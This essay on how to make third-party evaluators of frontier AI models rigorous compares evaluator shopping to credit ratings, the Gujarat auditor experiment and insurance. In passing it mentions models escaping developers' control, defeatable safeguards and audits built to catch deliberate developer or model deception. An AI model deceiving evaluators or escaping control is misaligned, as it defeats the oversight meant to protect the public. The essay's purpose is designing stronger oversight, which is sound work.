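The obvious way around it is for a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator before signing anything. Suppose its head of safety calls three evaluators and asks how each would describe a model whose safeguards an expert could defeat in two days. Two would call that a serious weakness, but the third would call it moderate because most attackers aren't experts. The developer could then sign with the third and still follow every rule by paying in advance, filing its entry and publishing the whole report.

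Bolton and colleagues expect informal talks like these between issuers and rating agencies to continue, and suggest that a regulator may need to audit for them. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that a law could separate informal advice from a rating, and think that a ban on discussing hypothetical products might infringe free speech. They add that an issuer can slightly change a product so that the old rating no longer applies. An AI developer could do this in an afternoon by adjusting a filter and giving the model a new version number. The register would have to include earlier results in the new version's entry and explain what had changed.

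If an office assigns the evaluator, a developer gains little by phoning evaluators to find out which one is lenient, because it cannot act on the answers. This is the main advantage of assignment over rules that govern only fees and publication.

### When the people who rely on the result pay for it

An evaluator that worked for the people who rely on its assessments would have no reason to please the developer, but someone would have to pay it. Investors used to pay for credit ratings, until the early 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp repeat the usual explanation that this ended because photocopiers made ratings easy to share.

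Suppose 100 companies are deciding whether to use a model. A thorough assessment costs $1 million and would be worth $30,000 to each of them, or $3 million in total. If all 100 buy it, each pays $10,000. If only 20 are interested, each would have to pay $50,000, more than it is worth to them. At least 34 companies have to buy for the price to fall below $30,000, and no company wants to commit first.

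Each company would also rather wait and copy the others. If a large bank buys the report and then adopts the AI model, the others can guess the report's findings. Investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model similarly learn from a bond's price without paying for a rating. Skreta and Veldkamp expect that payment by investors would produce fewer but more reliable ratings, and warn that the market could collapse entirely, which may be worse than biased ratings. Payment by buyers works best when some are large enough to pay for a report by themselves. For AI, these might be governments, insurers or the largest business customers.

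Most of the evidence concerns Egan-Jones, a small American credit rating agency that charges investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk and its rating changes were more informative, which Xia attributes to S&P's concern for its reputation. But Egan-Jones started covering companies at different times and for its own reasons, so something else may have changed at those companies too. Fitch charged issuers, and its growth either worsened the established agencies' ratings or made no difference.

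*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, especially where agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate ratings. Managers gain less from hiding a problem when an outsider is likely to report it anyway.

Egan-Jones didn't have to be the best agency to have these effects, and it probably wasn't. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Investors who pay for ratings also have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes at least three occasions when Egan-Jones's founder, who was also its primary analyst, learned whether a client stood to gain from a rise or a fall in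 an investment. In AI, a business that had built its product on a model might want a favorable report, and a rival developer might pay for a harsh one.

Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models competition between agencies paid by issuers and agencies paid by investors. In the model, investor-paid agencies are more accurate, but free-riding keeps them from taking over the market. Having both types can also leave society worse off, because people pay twice for much of the same information.

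That duplication may be worthwhile in AI if it makes other evaluators more careful. But an evaluator hired by customers has no right to see an unreleased model, and can test only what the public can use. To reproduce Xia's result for decisions about release, a law would have to give at least one such evaluator the same access as those the developer hires.

### Making evaluators pay for careless work

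Liability did far more than competition to keep sellers honest in the laboratory, which is one argument for making evaluators liable for the dangers they miss. Credit rating agencies have mostly avoided liability for their ratings. Bolton and colleagues note that US law exempted them from one kind of claim over misleading statements, and that they won most lawsuits by arguing that ratings were free speech.

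The penalty needed to deter careless work depends on how often it is caught. An evaluator that charges $2 million for a thorough assessment and does $200,000 worth of work keeps an extra $1.8 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $36 million to make this unprofitable, which is more than many evaluators could pay. Liability and retesting work better together, because retesting lowers the penalty needed. If a regulator retested one assessment in five and always recognised shoddy work, $9 million would be enough.

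Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors facing heavy liability would refuse to assess the riskiest systems, where their work matters most. They also describe a developer suing an auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. They propose legal protection for auditors that follow accepted good practice, as long as the developer or the auditor remains responsible for any harm. Such a rule would protect an auditor that made an honest mistake, but not one that skipped half the tests.

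### Insurers as the client

AI Frontiers would replace licensed verifiers with mandatory liability insurance for developers. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster wants an accurate assessment, so it should choose a strict evaluator. Insurers can also have a broader view than their customers. The blog of the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs one house ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from it. (The post's author works for an AI insurance start-up.)

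An insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. In the earlier example, a weakness costs $50 million to fix and has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The fix is worth $50 million to the insurer only if it would have to pay at least $5 billion in a disaster. It would pay less than that if the courts held the developer liable for only a tenth of the damage, or $2 billion, or if the policy stopped at $1 billion. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability. Because a low policy limit would also weaken the insurer's reason to want the fix, a law requiring insurance would have to require a high limit too.

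#### Can insurers price a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

Insurers usually set prices from past losses. If each of five frontier developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 60%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be about 95%. An insurer therefore couldn't learn much from ten years without a catastrophe about which figure is right, although the fair price of $5 billion of cover is $50 million a year at the higher risk and $5 million at the lower one.

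Insurers would have to rely on models of the risk instead, and Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says good ones don't yet exist for frontier AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for official permission to limit what they would owe for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. AI-specific cover is still unusual, and Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes a view that compulsory audits would help insurers to offer it. If so, insurers need good audits before they can be useful clients for auditors.

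Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary failures in AI products and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers will soon have data on chatbots that give customers wrong prices, but not on models that escape their developers' control and do billions of dollars of damage.

Other proposals try to cover the extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require developers to issue. Buyers of these bonds earn interest in normal years and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) would have the government provide the insurance and charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. Trout recommends linking the fee to the computing power used. That is easier to measure than safety, but if the fee depended on computing power alone,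 careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs using the same amount.

#### Would insurers compete on leniency too?

If developers choose their insurer, one with too little capital could undercut a more careful competitor. For example, an insurer with only $500 million might sell $5 billion of cover. If there is a 1% chance of a claim for the full amount, a fair premium is $50 million. But this insurer can't lose more than $500 million, so its own expected loss is about $5 million. It can profitably charge $20 million and ask few questions, and a careful insurer would lose the customer. After a disaster, the undercapitalized insurer could pay victims only a tenth of the cover it sold.

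Financial regulators normally make insurers hold enough capital to pay claims, and this rule would matter more for AI safety than the number of insurers. An executive could still sell cheap policies for years and retire before a claim arrived, but the company, unlike an evaluator, would have its own money at stake.

Insurance might do little for disclosure. An insurer that commissions an excellent report has no reason to publish it, and may prefer to keep the findings from other insurers. Regulators could require insurers to publish a summary, along with the premium and the coverage limit. If one developer paid three times as much as another for the same cover, readers would have some evidence that its insurer saw more risk, even without seeing either report.

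### Who checks the evaluators?

Gujarat already had accreditation and rotation rules when its auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. Audit teams had to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. These rules didn't prevent the misreporting because hardly anyone checked the readings and each factory chose the next auditor.

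There is little other evidence on rotation. When the US Congress reformed financial auditing in 2002, three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. Rotation seems more promising if someone other than the developer picks the next evaluator. The current evaluator would then know that an unfamiliar firm might soon examine the same things, and that firm could build its reputation by finding what the first one missed.

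Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the scandals at Enron and other companies. It would accredit evaluators and could fine them or remove their accreditation. It could also have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to limit the industry's influence.

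Retesting should be easier in one way for AI than for factory smoke, which changes from week to week, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model and its settings for someone else to test. The second tester shouldn't be competing for the same clients. In Gujarat, the colleges couldn't audit the factories they checked, and a government institute could retest AI models. Regulators should be careful about copying the Gujarat bonus, because it rewarded auditors for matching the retest. An AI evaluator may find a danger that the second tester misses, and it shouldn't lose money for that. Paying extra for findings that others can reproduce would avoid the problem.

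#### Labels for how deep an audit went

The same proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor relies on | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Largely the developer's own statements | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers | Accreditation, published terms, cooling-off periods between jobs, varied sources of income |
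| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Continuous access to the whole company | The developer can't pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

These labels prevent a developer from presenting a shallow level 1 audit as a more thorough level 2 audit, so evaluators can compete on price within a level without quietly doing less. This works only if someone checks that the work matches the label. Otherwise, evaluators will compete by giving audits a higher level than the work supports.

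The independence rules have a gap because they ban payment by the developer only from level 3, which wasn't yet feasible when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies, and developers could pay for assessments at both levels. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for assessments.

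Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, but there are only about five or six frontier developers. An evaluator could meet the limit by also working for smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of testing. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher threshold.

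### Combinations that reward rigour

Each of these rules can be evaded if it is used alone. The next table shows four ways to combine them and what evaluators would compete on under each.

| Combination | What would win an evaluator more work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses, pays in advance, registers every approach and publishes every result, and a public body retests a sample | Price, speed and a good name with developers | Phone calls beforehand, and hopes of the next contract |
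| An office assigns evaluators at a fixed fee, retests a sample and gives more work to those whose findings hold up | Accuracy | It needs several competent evaluators |
| Well-capitalised insurers choose the evaluators and have to publish summaries | Helping insurers predict losses | Rare catastrophes, and harm that no insurer has to pay for |
| The developer chooses one evaluator, an office assigns another, and both publish | Finding what the other missed | Two audits to pay for |

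The second combination is closest to the one that worked in Gujarat. Auditors there couldn't win a factory's business by being lenient, but in the second year they competed for a bonus that went to the more accurate half. Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even under the old system, so there may be some demand for rigour that better rules could build on.

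The fourth combination still lets the developer hire an evaluator who knows its systems. Suppose the developer chooses a lenient evaluator that catches only 10% of dangerous models, and a second, assigned evaluator catches 70%. If their misses are independent, a dangerous model gets past the lenient evaluator 90% of the time but past both only 27% of the time. The lenient evaluator also looks bad whenever it misses something it should have seen and the assigned evaluator finds it.

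#### A lottery with two tickets

Random assignment requires enough evaluators to draw from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working, and they wanted more factories than the researchers could assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators of frontier AI, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred people in total.

Suppose that only two evaluators can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them has just hired its team leader from the developer. A cooling-off rule would exclude that evaluator, leaving only one for the lottery. Having the office assign the remaining evaluator would still help, because the developer couldn't reject it or end its contract after an unfavourable draft report. The office could also randomly choose which results to retest and which outside specialists join the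 team. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers for limited roles in audits, which would give the office more people to choose from.

A small pool also makes it hard to punish bad work. If retests show that one of two evaluators has been careless, dropping it would leave the office dependent on the other. With more evaluators, the office could drop the careless one and still have a choice. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can use a larger pool to avoid good evaluators.
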